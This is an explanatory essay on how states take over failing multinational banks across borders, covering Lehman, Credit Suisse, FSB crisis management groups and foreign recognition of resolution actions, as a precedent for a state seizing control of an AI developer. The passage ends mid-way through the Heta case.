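# Taking control of an AI developer across borders: crisis management groups and foreign recognition

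## Lehman's failure and the problem of a firm in many countries

A company that operates in many countries is subject to many legal systems, and no single state has authority over all of it if it fails or a government decides to take it over. Bank regulators learned how much this matters in September 2008, when the New York investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and each country's authorities dealt with the part within their reach. Governments have since made arrangements for taking over large international banks together. Whether similar arrangements could work for a company that builds advanced AI is a newer question, and the banks are the closest precedent.

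A large firm is usually a group, made up of a parent company and the other companies it owns, called subsidiaries. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, with its own assets, debts and directors, under the law of the country that registered it. A branch is an office that a company keeps in another country. It has no separate legal existence, so its debts are the company's debts. Lehman's main London company, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), was a subsidiary of the New York parent and had 13 overseas branches of its own, according to *Lehman Brothers*, an account by PwC, the accounting firm that took charge of the London company after the collapse. The home state is the state whose law governs the parent. A host state is any other state where the group has a subsidiary, a branch, a data center or staff. For Lehman, the United States was the home state and Britain was one of dozens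 of host states.

### Why banks get a procedure of their own

Most companies that cannot pay their debts go into court-run bankruptcy. In the United States, filing triggers an "automatic stay", which halts lawsuits and most other attempts to collect debts while the court decides who gets what. A furniture maker can survive this because its machines will still be there in six months. A bank is more vulnerable because it makes today's payments with money it has just borrowed. *Bankruptcy* (2011), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites a legal expert who said that Lehman had to refinance about $100 billion every day even before the crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, argued in *Effective Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) that ordinary liquidation freezes a bank's balance sheet, typically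 in several countries at once, and rapidly destroys the value of its assets through fire sales and long litigation.

States therefore give banks a separate procedure, resolution, in which a public authority takes over the failing bank and reorganizes it outside ordinary bankruptcy. The authority can replace the managers, sell the viable parts, move vital operations into a temporary "bridge bank", or write down what the bank owes so that shareholders and creditors absorb the loss. Depositors keep access to their accounts throughout. The United States had such a procedure for deposit-taking banks long before 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* explains that a holding company such as Lehman's parent company came under the ordinary Bankruptcy Code instead. In testimony the year after the collapse, Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer quoted Ben Bernanke, then chairman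 of the Federal Reserve, as saying that the Code was adequate for most financial companies but not for one whose failure endangers the whole economy (Miller, 2009).

### One proceeding or many

A good resolution law settles who is in charge inside one country, but lawyers have long disagreed about who should be in charge across borders. Universalists want one proceeding under one law, usually that of the country where the firm has its head office, to govern all the firm's assets worldwide. Territorialists want each state to deal with the assets within its borders under its own law. According to Ramos and Solana (2020), in *Bank Resolution and Creditor Distribution*, a single proceeding is cheaper and lets all creditors judge their position by the same rules. However, it also leaves local creditors dependent on a foreign official, when their own authorities have a duty to protect them.

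Strictly, this argument concerns a single company with branches and assets abroad. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010), in which supervisors reviewed four failures from 2008, notes that neither principle settles what happens to a group. A subsidiary goes through its own local proceeding whichever principle the host state follows. A single proceeding for the parent and all its subsidiaries would require a treaty with agreed rules on who leads, how creditors rank and which taxpayers pay. The supervisors doubted that states would agree on burden-sharing soon.

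States tend instead to ring-fence assets, which means that a host state holds local assets for local claimants or local needs, out of the home state's reach. It can do this before a crisis, by making a foreign bank keep a minimum of assets in the country, or during one. On 9 October 2008, the day Iceland took control of its bank Kaupthing, the German supervisor stopped payments from Kaupthing's German branch, and the Swiss supervisor did the same at the Geneva branch of Kaupthing's Luxembourg subsidiary. Claimants outside the country where assets are held can fare badly. Kaupthing's bank on the Isle of Man had placed roughly half its balance sheet with its London parent. When the parent went into administration, Britain's court-supervised insolvency procedure, more than £590 million of the island bank's assets froze there, against some £840 million that about 10,000 savers had deposited.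 The island's government offered up to £150 million of public money to compensate them in part.

The Basel supervisors disagreed about whether ring-fencing is good. Some held that it makes host authorities step in early, puts pressure on the home state to fix the problem, and leaves local operations better able to stand alone. Others replied that it deprives the rest of the group of cash, makes further defaults more likely, and shrinks the business that the home authority could otherwise sell whole. Ramos and Solana add an objection that applies to more than banks. If a host state holds on to a function that the entire group depends on, it can destroy the group and leave local creditors no better off, unless liquid assets are also located there.

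The supervisors had less doubt about what states would do. They expected ring-fencing in any serious crisis, because it had just happened between countries with common rules and long habits of cooperation. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together on the bank Fortis for years, but in September 2008 they read the same information differently and disagreed about how urgent it was, and Fortis broke up along national lines. Belgium, France and Luxembourg did agree on how to support Dexia, a Belgian and French bank. They split a guarantee of its borrowing 60.5, 36.5 and 3 percent, roughly in line with who owned the shares. So cooperation was possible, at least where the governments and institutions concerned already had a financial stake in the bank.

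### September 2008

Lehman ran as one business, but counts of its legal entities vary widely. The Basel supervisors count 2,985 in some 50 countries. Lehman's annual filing for 2007 listed 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, the figure GAO uses, while IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* gives more than 7,000 entities in 40 countries. The sources probably differ in what they thought worth listing. On any of these counts, the legal structure was a poor guide to the business, because one company could make a trade that another carried on its books. At the end of May 2008, the group reported $639 billion of assets and $613 billion of debts.

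Lehman's parent company in New York managed cash for the whole group, and the London company relied on the parent for the money to make its payments.

Hardly anyone at Lehman had prepared for failure. In *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2014), Fleming and Sarkar recount that management decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, partly because it believed that planning for bankruptcy would cause it. Lehman engaged the lawyers on 10 September, and on 14 September it still had a six-month wind-down in mind. The parent filed for bankruptcy on the morning of 15 September, which ended the flow of cash from New York to London. The same morning, in a makeshift courtroom at a London law office, a judge signed the order that put the European business into administration.

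The American brokerage company, Lehman Brothers Inc., did not file for bankruptcy that Monday. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept lending to it, and on 22 September Barclays, a British bank, completed the purchase of much of its business. The Basel supervisors compared the two companies to show how much access to cash matters. The American company also had a buyer, so cash was not the only difference between them. But Fleming and Sarkar judge that the sale would have failed without the central bank's money.

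After that, Lehman's companies entered separate insolvency proceedings in many countries. The parent and 22 affiliates went through the bankruptcy court in New York, and what was left of the brokerage was liquidated under a separate statute for securities firms. Other proceedings opened in Switzerland, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong, Germany, Luxembourg, Australia, the Netherlands and Bermuda. IFR counts at least 75 in all. Each proceeding had its own official, with duties to the creditors of one company, and many of those creditors were other Lehman companies. By April 2011, those companies had filed 630 claims, worth about $19.9 billion, against the American brokerage alone.

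The officials also had difficulty working out each company's position from its records, because Lehman's companies shared computer systems and the people who understood a given set of trades might work for any of them. Barclays took systems and staff along with the American business, and the Japanese bank Nomura took on much of the European workforce, but the administrators in London still needed those systems and staff to establish what their company owned and owed. PwC's inventory of the London estate lists 7,000 servers, 2,000 complex financial systems and 800,000 pending or failed trades. PwC also counts 2,400 transferred jobs among its achievements. The transfers were good for the employees, but they meant that people who knew where things were now worked for other firms.

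### Two courts and one clause

The sharpest legal conflict was between England and the United States, whose courts are used to working together. Perpetual, an Australian asset manager, had bought notes that a Lehman company in London had arranged under English law. A trustee company owned by the Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) held collateral that secured both the notes and a swap, a contract to exchange payments, with another Lehman company, Lehman Brothers Special Financing. Special Financing had first claim on the collateral unless it defaulted, in which case a "flip clause" put Perpetual first. Special Financing filed for bankruptcy on 3 October 2008, and both it and Perpetual claimed the collateral.

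The English Court of Appeal enforced the flip clause in *Perpetual Trustee v BNY* on 6 November 2009. The judges reasoned that Special Financing's right had been limited and conditional from the start, so the clause took away nothing the company had ever held outright. The bankruptcy court in New York reached the opposite result in *Lehman Brothers Special Financing v BNY* on 25 January 2010. US law forbids contract terms that change a party's rights because it has gone bankrupt, and the judge held that the flip clause was such a term. He added that he did not have to follow a foreign ruling that ran against US policy.

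Each ruling made sense within its own legal system, but the two courts had awarded the same collateral, held by BNY's trustee, to different people. The New York judge acknowledged the trustee's predicament, urged the parties to settle, and approved a settlement in December 2010. In July 2011, the UK Supreme Court kept to England's position and upheld the flip clause in *Belmont Park v BNY*, a related case over other Lehman notes.

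On 12 May 2009, some of the officials in charge of the Lehman companies signed a protocol, a voluntary statement of how they would share information and work together. The London administrators, who ran the most important company outside the United States, did not sign. The Basel supervisors point out that, for any such official, helping a sister company's estate may conflict with the duty to their own creditors. The American brokerage's trustee and the London administrators did not agree in principle on $38 billion of claims between their two estates until October 2012, according to Global Insolvency's *Lehman reaches $38 billion deal with European unit* (2012).

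### What the creditors got back

Many creditors recovered far more than expected at the time. A month after the filing, the price of the parent's senior bonds implied a recovery of 9 percent. *Creditor Recovery in Lehman’s Bankruptcy* (2019), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, calculates that outside creditors of the parent and its affiliates eventually received about 31 percent, compared with the 21 percent that the estate had forecast in 2011. Customers of the American brokerage got everything back, almost $190 billion. PwC, describing its own work in London, reports that unsecured creditors there received 100 pence in the pound, and that a surplus of about £7 billion remained to pay them interest.

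The better recoveries in New York came mainly from rising markets, which lifted the value of loans, real estate and private equity stakes while the proceedings dragged on. Once the New York Fed's economists discounted the payments for delay and for the years in which creditors could not use their money, the 31 percent recovery fell to between 21 and 26 percent. Senior creditors of failed financial firms had historically recovered about 59 percent. Clients whose securities were held by the London company also had to wait. Whittall's *Keeping the lights on at Lehman* reports that the administrators were still launching a scheme to speed up the return of client assets more than a year after the collapse.

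Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate from the court-appointed examiner that the abruptness of the filing cost the estate as much as $75 billion. For example, they say the estate lost 70 percent of the $48 billion that trading partners owed Lehman on derivatives contracts, which an orderly process could have unwound. They also record a dissenting view that the derivatives loss was never substantial, because trading partners had overstated their claims and the court later reduced them. Nobody has separated the damage caused by borders from the damage caused by bad planning or a terrible market. The effect of borders alone is easier to see in London's missing cash and in the collateral that two courts awarded to different owners.

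Governments concluded that home and host authorities have to plan together before a large bank fails, and they wrote this into an international standard, the Key Attributes. No such standard covers AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and offer them for use. A developer's central asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer may have its parent company in one state and its data centers, staff and subsidiaries in several others. If the home state decided to take control of the developer against its owners' wishes, perhaps within days, how much of the company would it get, and would foreign courts and governments accept what it had done?

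## Crisis management groups and cooperation agreements

The Financial Stability Board (2026), or FSB, includes the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, but it cannot make any of them follow the Key Attributes. Its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Any binding force the standard has comes from the laws that states pass to implement it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) adopted the twelve Key Attributes in October 2011, and G20 leaders endorsed them in Cannes the following month. They cover subjects ranging from the powers of a resolution authority to the treatment of creditors. The current edition, the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), keeps the 2011 wording of all twelve. Its annexes contain later guidance, which is not part of the standard.

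### Who sits in the group

Key Attribute 8 applies to financial firms whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. There were 29 such banks at the end of 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026). Each firm should have a crisis management group (CMG), in which authorities from the home state and the most important host states prepare for a cross-border crisis at that firm. A state belongs in the group if it is home or host to a part of the firm that matters for the firm's resolution. The group should include each member state's financial supervisors, central bank, resolution authority and finance ministry, and whoever runs its guarantee schemes, such as deposit insurance.

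The group keeps under review how well the authorities coordinate and share information, including with host states that have no seat. It also reviews progress on the recovery plan (the firm's own options for saving itself) and the resolution plan (what the authorities will do if it fails). Finally, it assesses whether the firm is "resolvable", meaning that the authorities have the legal powers and practical capacity to resolve it while protecting its vital functions, without loss to taxpayers or severe disruption to the financial system.

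The membership rule is written from the home state's perspective. A subsidiary can be a tiny part of a global bank and still hold a large share of a small country's deposits. That country may get no seat in the crisis management group, although under Key Attribute 8 the group should still cooperate closely with it.

In practice, crisis management groups also have a narrower membership than the standard calls for. The Financial Stability Board's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021) reports that they generally include resolution authorities and supervisors, but only some include central banks, deposit insurers or finance ministries. Home authorities make separate plans to bring in their own finance ministry as a resolution approaches. The officials who would have to commit public money may therefore know the plan less well than those who wrote it.

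### What the authorities promise each other

Each firm should also have a cooperation agreement between its home and host authorities. Key Attribute 9.1 sets out ten things that it should contain:

1. the objectives of cooperation and the way the CMG will work;
2. each authority's role, both during planning and in a crisis;
3. the procedure for sharing information, including with host states outside the group, with references to the national laws that permit sharing and the arrangements that keep the information confidential;
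4. how the authorities will work with each other and with the firm on its recovery and resolution plans;
5. how they will coordinate their assessments of whether the firm is resolvable;
6. a procedure for the home authority to inform and consult host authorities in good time when the firm's condition worsens materially, and before it takes any significant action;
7. a matching procedure for a host authority to inform and consult the home authority before it takes discretionary action;
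8. enough detail on how specific measures would work across borders, including bridge banks and bail-in, which means cancelling part of a firm's debt or converting it into shares;
9. a meeting of top officials, at least once a year, to review the overall strategy;
10. a review of the operational plans by senior officials, also at least once a year.

The sixth and seventh items are duties to inform and consult. Neither side needs the other's consent, so a home authority that has consulted its hosts can go ahead even if they disagree. The annex on cooperation agreements adds that the parties should define precisely which measures trigger these duties and state whether the agreement is binding.

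The eighth item takes the most legal work. According to the annex, the parties should agree on the conditions under which a host state will recognize a transfer of the bank's local assets, or of its shares in a local subsidiary, to a bridge bank or a buyer. They should also identify contracts and assets whose transfer would be legally uncertain, such as contracts governed by the law of a country where the bank has no presence.

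The Financial Stability Board found that most of the groups had signed agreements by 2021. The others met and exchanged information while they negotiated. Authorities can evidently plan in calm conditions without a signed agreement, but this is little evidence of whether they would need one in a crisis.

### The host's right to act alone

Key Attributes 7.1 to 7.3 concern the national laws that support these agreements. Under 7.1, the law that sets up a resolution authority should empower and strongly encourage it to seek a cooperative solution with foreign authorities wherever possible. Under 7.2, a state should have no rule that triggers action automatically because another state has intervened in a bank, such as a law that closes a foreign bank's local branch as soon as the home state takes over the bank.

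Key Attribute 7.3 deals with branches. The host state's own resolution law reaches a local subsidiary in the ordinary way, but the host authority needs specific powers over a branch of a foreign bank. It should be able to use them to support the home state's resolution, for example by ordering the transfer of local property to a bridge bank that the home authority has set up. (Key Attribute 7.5 covers the broader question of how a host state gives legal effect to foreign measures.)

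However, both 7.2 and 7.3 reserve the host's right to act alone. Under 7.2, it may do so if domestic stability requires it and effective international cooperation is lacking. Under 7.3, it may in exceptional cases use its powers over a branch on its own initiative if the home state is not acting or is taking too little account of the host's financial stability. It should first notify and consult the home authority, and consider the effect on other countries. The exception for branches does not apply where states have already bound themselves to respect the home state's resolution, as EU members have under EU directives.

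The Key Attributes provide no outside body to rule on whether cooperation has failed, so the host decides for itself and can still ring-fence. The arrangement can give the host fewer reasons to do so by showing in advance what the home authority intends to do and how local depositors will fare. That may not always be enough, as the breakup of Fortis showed.

### Information

Under Key Attribute 12, states should remove any legal, regulatory or policy obstacle to the exchange of information about a firm between the relevant authorities, at home and across borders, in normal times and in a crisis. They may restrict very sensitive information to top officials, but those officials should be able to share it.

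Sharing confidential information often requires legislation, because bank supervisors are normally bound by law to secrecy. The annex on information sharing describes "legal gateways", provisions that let an authority disclose confidential material to named recipients or for named purposes. The recipient has to offer adequate protection. It should use the information only for resolution work, limit it to staff who need it, and pass it on only with the supplying authority's consent. If a court or parliament demands the material, the recipient should tell that authority and resist disclosure as far as the law allows. States should also exempt the material from freedom of information laws.

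The second half of Key Attribute 12 covers the bank's own records. A bank should keep an inventory of its main information systems, listing where each is located and which legal entities and functions rely on it. It should hold certain information separately for each legal entity, including guarantees between group companies. It also has to show, while it is still healthy, that it can produce the essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours. Lehman's administrators would have needed records of this kind.

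### How the groups work

The Financial Stability Board based its 2021 good practices on its 2020 survey of authorities in twelve jurisdictions. It organized them around 16 outcomes, which cover how the groups are run, the review of strategies and plans, the bank's own capabilities, and coordination between authorities in a crisis. All the groups met at least once a year. Many home authorities invited the bank to present its progress and answer questions, and gave it coordinated feedback afterwards. Some groups had begun to write playbooks setting out what each authority would have to do at each stage of a resolution, and some were planning simulations. Members also valued bilateral calls and workshops, because officials who already know each other find it easier to coordinate in a hurry.

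Every respondent said the groups had been effective in meeting their overall objectives. However, the respondents were the authorities that run the groups, and no globally important bank had yet failed under the new arrangements. Respondents also wanted deeper and more frequent exchanges of information, and more testing of the banks' capabilities and their own cooperation.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

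Credit Suisse was the first of the world's systemically important banks to reach the point of failure after 2011. Its customers began to leave in large numbers in October 2022, when withdrawals reached 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor and resolution authority, had been calling intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group since that summer, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

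The group had prepared a "single point of entry" resolution, in which one authority, normally in the home state, uses its powers on the parent company alone. FINMA would have bailed in the bondholders of the Swiss parent while the foreign subsidiaries stayed open. In such a plan, the host authorities mainly need to recognize the home state's actions and refrain from acting separately. FINMA worked with the group to value the bank for this purpose in November 2022 and again in March 2023. The valuations suggested that after a full bail-in Credit Suisse would have reopened with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times the regulatory minimum. Members had near-final draft documents, and the host authorities confirmed that they were ready to support the resolution and confident that it could go ahead.

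Withdrawals from Credit Suisse accelerated again on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss central bank for up to 50 billion francs of emergency funding. By 19 March, FINMA judged that the bank was no longer viable because it was running out of cash, even though it still met its capital requirements.

The Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's other global bank, to buy Credit Suisse. Zhang (2026) sets out the terms in *Too Scared to Use*. The central bank supplied $108 billion of liquidity, the government offered UBS about $10 billion of cover against losses, and the authorities wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse bonds. Shareholders got no vote on the deal but received something for their shares.

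The Financial Stability Board reports that the Swiss authorities doubted whether the prepared strategy would restore confidence in Credit Suisse. They also worried about how imposing losses on bondholders would affect markets, and whether the mechanics of a bail-in would work. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter was unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to try closing a global bank. Yet FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning only months before the rescue, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

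#### American securities law

One of the mechanical difficulties came from the law of a host state, the United States. A company that offers securities to investors there, such as the new shares that bondholders may receive in a bail-in, must generally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. FINMA can cancel a Swiss bank's debts under Swiss law, but it cannot waive a US registration rule for bondholders in the United States.

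FINMA worked on technical issues of this kind with the SEC and with the American and British bank authorities. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that no material obstacle remained by March 2023. But it concluded that banks and authorities needed to address the legal issues they had identified in cross-border bail-in, and it later set up a task force of resolution and market authorities. Securities law was still on the task force's agenda when the FSB reported in January 2026. So the hosts' statements of readiness in 2023 probably meant that there was a workable solution for Credit Suisse, but not a general one for the next bank.

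The episode also shows a gap in the membership rule. Officials who can delay a takeover may work for an agency whose main job is unrelated to failing banks, and they also need to see the plan early.

#### Hosts outside the group

Credit Suisse operated in more countries than its CMG had members. The Financial Stability Board looked at the 2023 bank failures together and found that communication within CMGs had generally worked well, but that there were problems with the timing and content of information for authorities outside them, and with the channels for sharing it. Before the CMGs were activated, some authorities exchanged information through supervisory colleges, where a bank's supervisors meet in ordinary times.

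Part of the delay arose because a home authority cannot send confidential material to a foreign agency until the two have agreed on how to protect it, and in a crisis nobody has time to negotiate. Arrangements made beforehand had worked well. Guidance from 2015 already provided for home and host authorities to assess together how important a bank is in a country without a seat on its crisis management group, but few hosts had used it.

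In January 2026, the FSB added a note on keeping host authorities informed to its good practices of 2021. Its survey of members had identified further reasons to do so besides the size of the local business, including the host's time zone. News of a European rescue on a Sunday evening reaches Asian markets first, and the authorities there have to answer questions about a decision they may have had no part in. Home authorities could admit more hosts as observers or form regional subgroups, but members cautioned that a wider audience can make discussion in the group less candid.

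### What is unfinished

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) now describes the remaining problems in bank resolution as gaps in execution more than in policy. Apart from bail-in, the main problem is funding, because a bank that has just been recapitalized can still run out of cash if customers keep leaving, as Credit Suisse's customers did. The FSB reports that home and host authorities have still not settled who should cover a shortfall in a foreign currency, which matters because a central bank can create only its own currency. Authorities also receive information about a bank's cash too slowly for a run that unfolds over hours. They have more work to do on the legal recognition of cross-border transfers and the speed of regulatory approvals.

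In 2026, the FSB planned to review public funding for banks in resolution and to begin a strategic review of all its work on crisis preparedness.

### Do officials use the plans?

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that officials will not use an untested procedure in a panic, however carefully they have prepared it, and that this is a bigger problem than unfinished details. He writes mainly about the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required large financial firms to write resolution plans, or "living wills", and created a new power to take over failing financial companies. After fifteen years, regulators had never used that power.

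He argues that a plan for one firm cannot calm a panic that has spread to many. In March 2023, American regulators guaranteed all the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, more than 90 percent of which had been uninsured, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to the whole banking sector. He also argues that officials facing a run will choose a rescue. In the first days, they cannot tell whether one bank is in trouble or all of them are. Investors and depositors are lobbying for a rescue, a mistake could cause a recession, and a rescue has worked before.

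Silicon Valley Bank is weak evidence about CMGs because it was not one of the global banks required to have one, and it had filed its first living will only about three months before it failed. The Financial Stability Board also counts its failure as an effective resolution, because the authorities used a bridge bank and did not rescue the shareholders. Credit Suisse is much better evidence. Zhang regards its troubles as confined to one bank, so his first argument does not explain the Swiss decision, but his second does. The plan was ready, the hosts had agreed to support it, and ministers still preferred a merger.

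The FSB replies that preparation gave the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" to the merger. This claim has some support. FINMA has said that it would have imposed the bail-in that same Sunday if the merger talks had failed, whereas Lehman's managers and regulators had no comparable plan. But the FSB was judging its own standard, and the merger meant that the hosts never had to act on their promises. The fallback does not seem to have given the Swiss much bargaining power either, judging by the terms UBS obtained.

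Zhang's evidence is therefore stronger on what officials will choose, but the FSB has a fair case that planning gave them more options. Those options could matter a great deal to a government with no willing buyer.

Zhang proposes that regulators practice on real failures. He would lower the asset threshold at which American firms come under the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, so that regulators could learn on cases where a mistake would do less damage. As a comparison, he points to the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs in the 2008 crisis but only two months to set up thirteen in the pandemic, when staff had the earlier programs to copy. His proposal depends on a supply of middle-sized failures, which he sees no hope of in Switzerland, where UBS is the only large bank left.

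## How one state gives effect to another state's takeover of a bank

If FINMA had gone ahead with the bail-in of Credit Suisse in March 2023, a Swiss order would have had to change the rights of people in London and New York. A state's orders have legal force only in its own territory. Elsewhere, courts apply their own country's rules, called private international law, to decide which country's law governs a contract or a piece of property. An English judge will treat a loan made under English law as still owing, even if a foreign central bank has decreed otherwise, unless English law requires the judge to accept the decree.

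Home and host states can get around this in three ways. The first is recognition, in which the host state accepts that the foreign takeover has legal effect in its territory. The second is a support measure, in which the host authority uses its own powers to produce the same result, as Key Attribute 7.3 provides for branches. The third is contractual recognition, in which the bank's lenders and trading partners agree in their contracts that a foreign authority's decision will bind them.

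### What the international standard asks for

Under Key Attribute 7.5, states should have transparent and fast processes for giving effect to foreign resolution measures, through either recognition or support measures. The Financial Stability Board's aim is for the home authority to be able to "gain rapid control" over a local branch, the shares in a local subsidiary, or the bank's local assets. In return, the home state must treat creditors equitably, wherever they are.

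The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) adds contractual recognition. The Board preferred recognition by statute, but it regarded contract clauses as critical until states had passed such statutes, and as a useful complement afterwards. Its consultation dealt with two problems, the bail-in of debt issued under foreign law and the early termination of financial contracts. Many of these contracts let a trading partner end the deal when a bank enters resolution, and if thousands of partners do this at once, the bank loses its hedges and its cash. The Key Attributes therefore let a resolution authority suspend these termination rights briefly, for example for two business days, but a partner whose contract is under foreign law may be able to ignore the suspension unless it has agreed to respect it.

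Article 55 of the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive requires banks to include a clause in many of their contracts under non-EU law in which the other party accepts bail-in. The clause binds only the people who signed the contract, and a court in the relevant country still has to enforce it.

### The European Union and Britain

EU members automatically recognize each other's bank reorganizations. As Ramos and Solana explain, a 2001 directive gives the home state's decisions the same effect in every other member state as they have at home. Articles 93 to 98 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), cover takeovers by states outside the EU.

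Article 93 allows treaties with states outside the EU on cooperation between authorities, but not treaties about a particular bank. Article 94 applies until such a treaty is in place. If the bank has subsidiaries, significant branches or assets in at least two member states, a college of European authorities tries to agree on whether to recognize the takeover. If the college fails to agree, or there is no college, each national authority decides for itself.

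Article 94 also lets the authorities support the foreign takeover. They can use their resolution powers on the bank's assets in their territory, and on assets elsewhere that their own law governs. They can complete a transfer of shares in a local subsidiary, and order others to do what is needed to complete it. They can also override contract terms that would let counterparties terminate because of the takeover, provided that the bank keeps paying and delivering. The power over shares is probably the most useful to a home state that wants control, because whoever holds the shares can appoint the subsidiary's directors.

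The remaining articles cover refusal (95), independent action against a local branch (96), non-binding cooperation arrangements, including CMGs (97), and confidentiality (98).

Under section 89H of Britain's Banking Act 2009, once a foreign authority has notified the Bank of England of its action, the Bank must recognize it, refuse to recognize it, or recognize part of it. The Treasury must approve the decision. Under section 89I, a recognized action has the same legal effect as if someone with the proper authority had taken it under British law.

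The EU and British grounds for refusal are nearly identical:

1. **Financial stability.** Recognition would harm the host's financial system or, under the EU rule, another member state's. This protects the host from a plan that steadies the bank at home by moving the trouble abroad.
2. **A local branch.** The host needs to take its own action at the branch to meet the goals of its resolution law. This preserves the host's freedom to ring-fence.
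3. **Unequal treatment.** Creditors in the host state, especially depositors, would do worse than creditors in the home state with similar rights.
4. **Public money.** Recognition would have material fiscal implications for the host, so this ground protects its taxpayers.
5. **Conflict with the host's law.** In Britain, this means a breach of the Human Rights Act, which covers property and fair hearings. The EU version covers any effect contrary to national law, which is far wider.

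The British authorities can refuse only on these five grounds, so a home state can check its plan against them beforehand. None of them mentions national security, which would obviously worry a state hosting part of an AI developer.

#### PrivatBank

The Bank of England has used this procedure only once, according to its page *International co-ordination*, updated in April 2026. The case was that of PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest commercial bank, which Ukraine nationalized in December 2016 after serious allegations of fraud. The rescue included a bail-in of four loans under English law from a British financing company, according to the Treasury minister's statement to Parliament, *PrivatBank (Recognition of Third-Country Resolution Action) Instrument 2021* (Glen, 2021).

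Recognition took effect on 14 May 2021, almost four and a half years after Ukraine acted. The delay is weak evidence of how fast the Bank can decide, because it has no duty to do so until somebody notifies it. The decision covered only the four loans, not the nationalization as a whole, so it settled who owed what but gave Ukraine no new control over anything in Britain.

Such a decision cannot be appealed, but a creditor could have asked a court to review its legality. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Bank of England first bail-in recognition* reports that nobody did so in time. The firm also found it unclear how the Bank of England had weighed the lawsuits then challenging the takeover in Ukraine and elsewhere.

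Since December 2022, the Bank has had no duty to decide whether to recognise a foreign resolution action if the foreign bank is under Russia sanctions or a sanctioned person owns or controls it. Better Regulation's *Disapplication of Banking Act 2009 requirement to recognise third-country resolution actions* (2022) reproduces the rule. So even a statutory duty to consider recognition can be removed when relations between two governments break down.

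### The United States

American law has no equivalent administrative procedure, so a foreign authority generally has to ask a court (Guo 2020, *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions*). The obvious route is Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which deals with foreign insolvencies but excludes foreign banks that have a branch or agency in the United States. Even where Chapter 15 applies, judges have discretion over most of the help they can give.

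That leaves comity, the practice by which one country's courts respect another country's official acts without being bound to do so. The US Supreme Court gave the classic account in *Hilton v Guyot* (1895), where it declined to enforce a French judgment because French courts would have re-examined an American one. Comity is hard to plan around because judges weigh it case by case and may find a bank regulator's order unfamiliar. Gleeson (2015), in *Making Failure Feasible*, argues that most courts recognize a foreign bankruptcy more readily than an administrative procedure they cannot classify.

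Recognition is harder still to obtain in China, where bankruptcy law requires a treaty or reciprocity and adds several public policy exceptions. Guo concludes that these conditions make recognition extremely difficult, and that Chinese authorities have preferred to protect local interests.

### Two court tests

#### Novo Banco

In June 2014, Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company, lent about $785 million to Banco Espírito Santo, a Portuguese bank. The contract was governed by English law and gave jurisdiction to the English courts. Banco Espírito Santo collapsed within weeks, and on 3 August the Portuguese central bank moved much of the failed bank's business to a bridge bank, Novo Banco.

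On 22 December, the central bank declared that the Oak loan had never been transferred. Portuguese law excluded debts to the failed bank's large shareholders from the transfer, and the central bank believed that Oak had lent on behalf of Goldman Sachs, which it counted as a large shareholder. Gatehouse Law's *Revisiting Goldman Sachs v Banco Novo [2018] UKSC 34* notes that the declaration took effect as of 3 August. The first repayment, due a week after the declaration, was not paid.

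Goldman Sachs and other investors, who had taken over Oak's rights, sued Novo Banco in London. They argued that the August transfer had made Novo Banco the borrower, and that a later announcement in Lisbon could not undo this. A High Court judge let the claim proceed in 2015, but the Court of Appeal stopped it in 2016. The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* in July 2018.

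The 2001 directive required English courts to give the Portuguese measures the effect they had in Portugal. The investors could not rely on the August transfer and ignore the December decision, which determined under Portuguese law what the transfer had covered. Novo Banco had therefore never become a party to the loan or to its English jurisdiction clause. Anyone who thought the central bank had acted unlawfully had to challenge it in Portugal, where proceedings were already under way.

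This is the strongest form of recognition, because an English court accepted a foreign authority's later statement of what it had transferred and ruled against lenders who had bargained for English law. But the final ruling came three and a half years after the December decision.

#### Heta

Austria nationalized Hypo Alpe Adria, an Austrian bank that had belonged to BayernLB, a German bank largely owned by the state of Bavaria. In 2014, Austria passed a special law that cancelled some of Hypo Alpe Adria's debts, including loans from BayernLB. The bank gave up its license and became Heta, a company for winding down what was left. In March 2015, the Austrian regulator suspended Heta's debt payments.

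BayernLB sued in Munich for repayment. On 8 May 2015, the regional court ruled for BayernLB and refused to give the Austrian measures effect in Germany. It reasoned in part that the EU rules that would have obliged it to follow the measures did not apply, because Heta was no longer a bank and nobody was trying to restore it to health. Two months later, Austria's Constitutional Court struck down the 2014 law.

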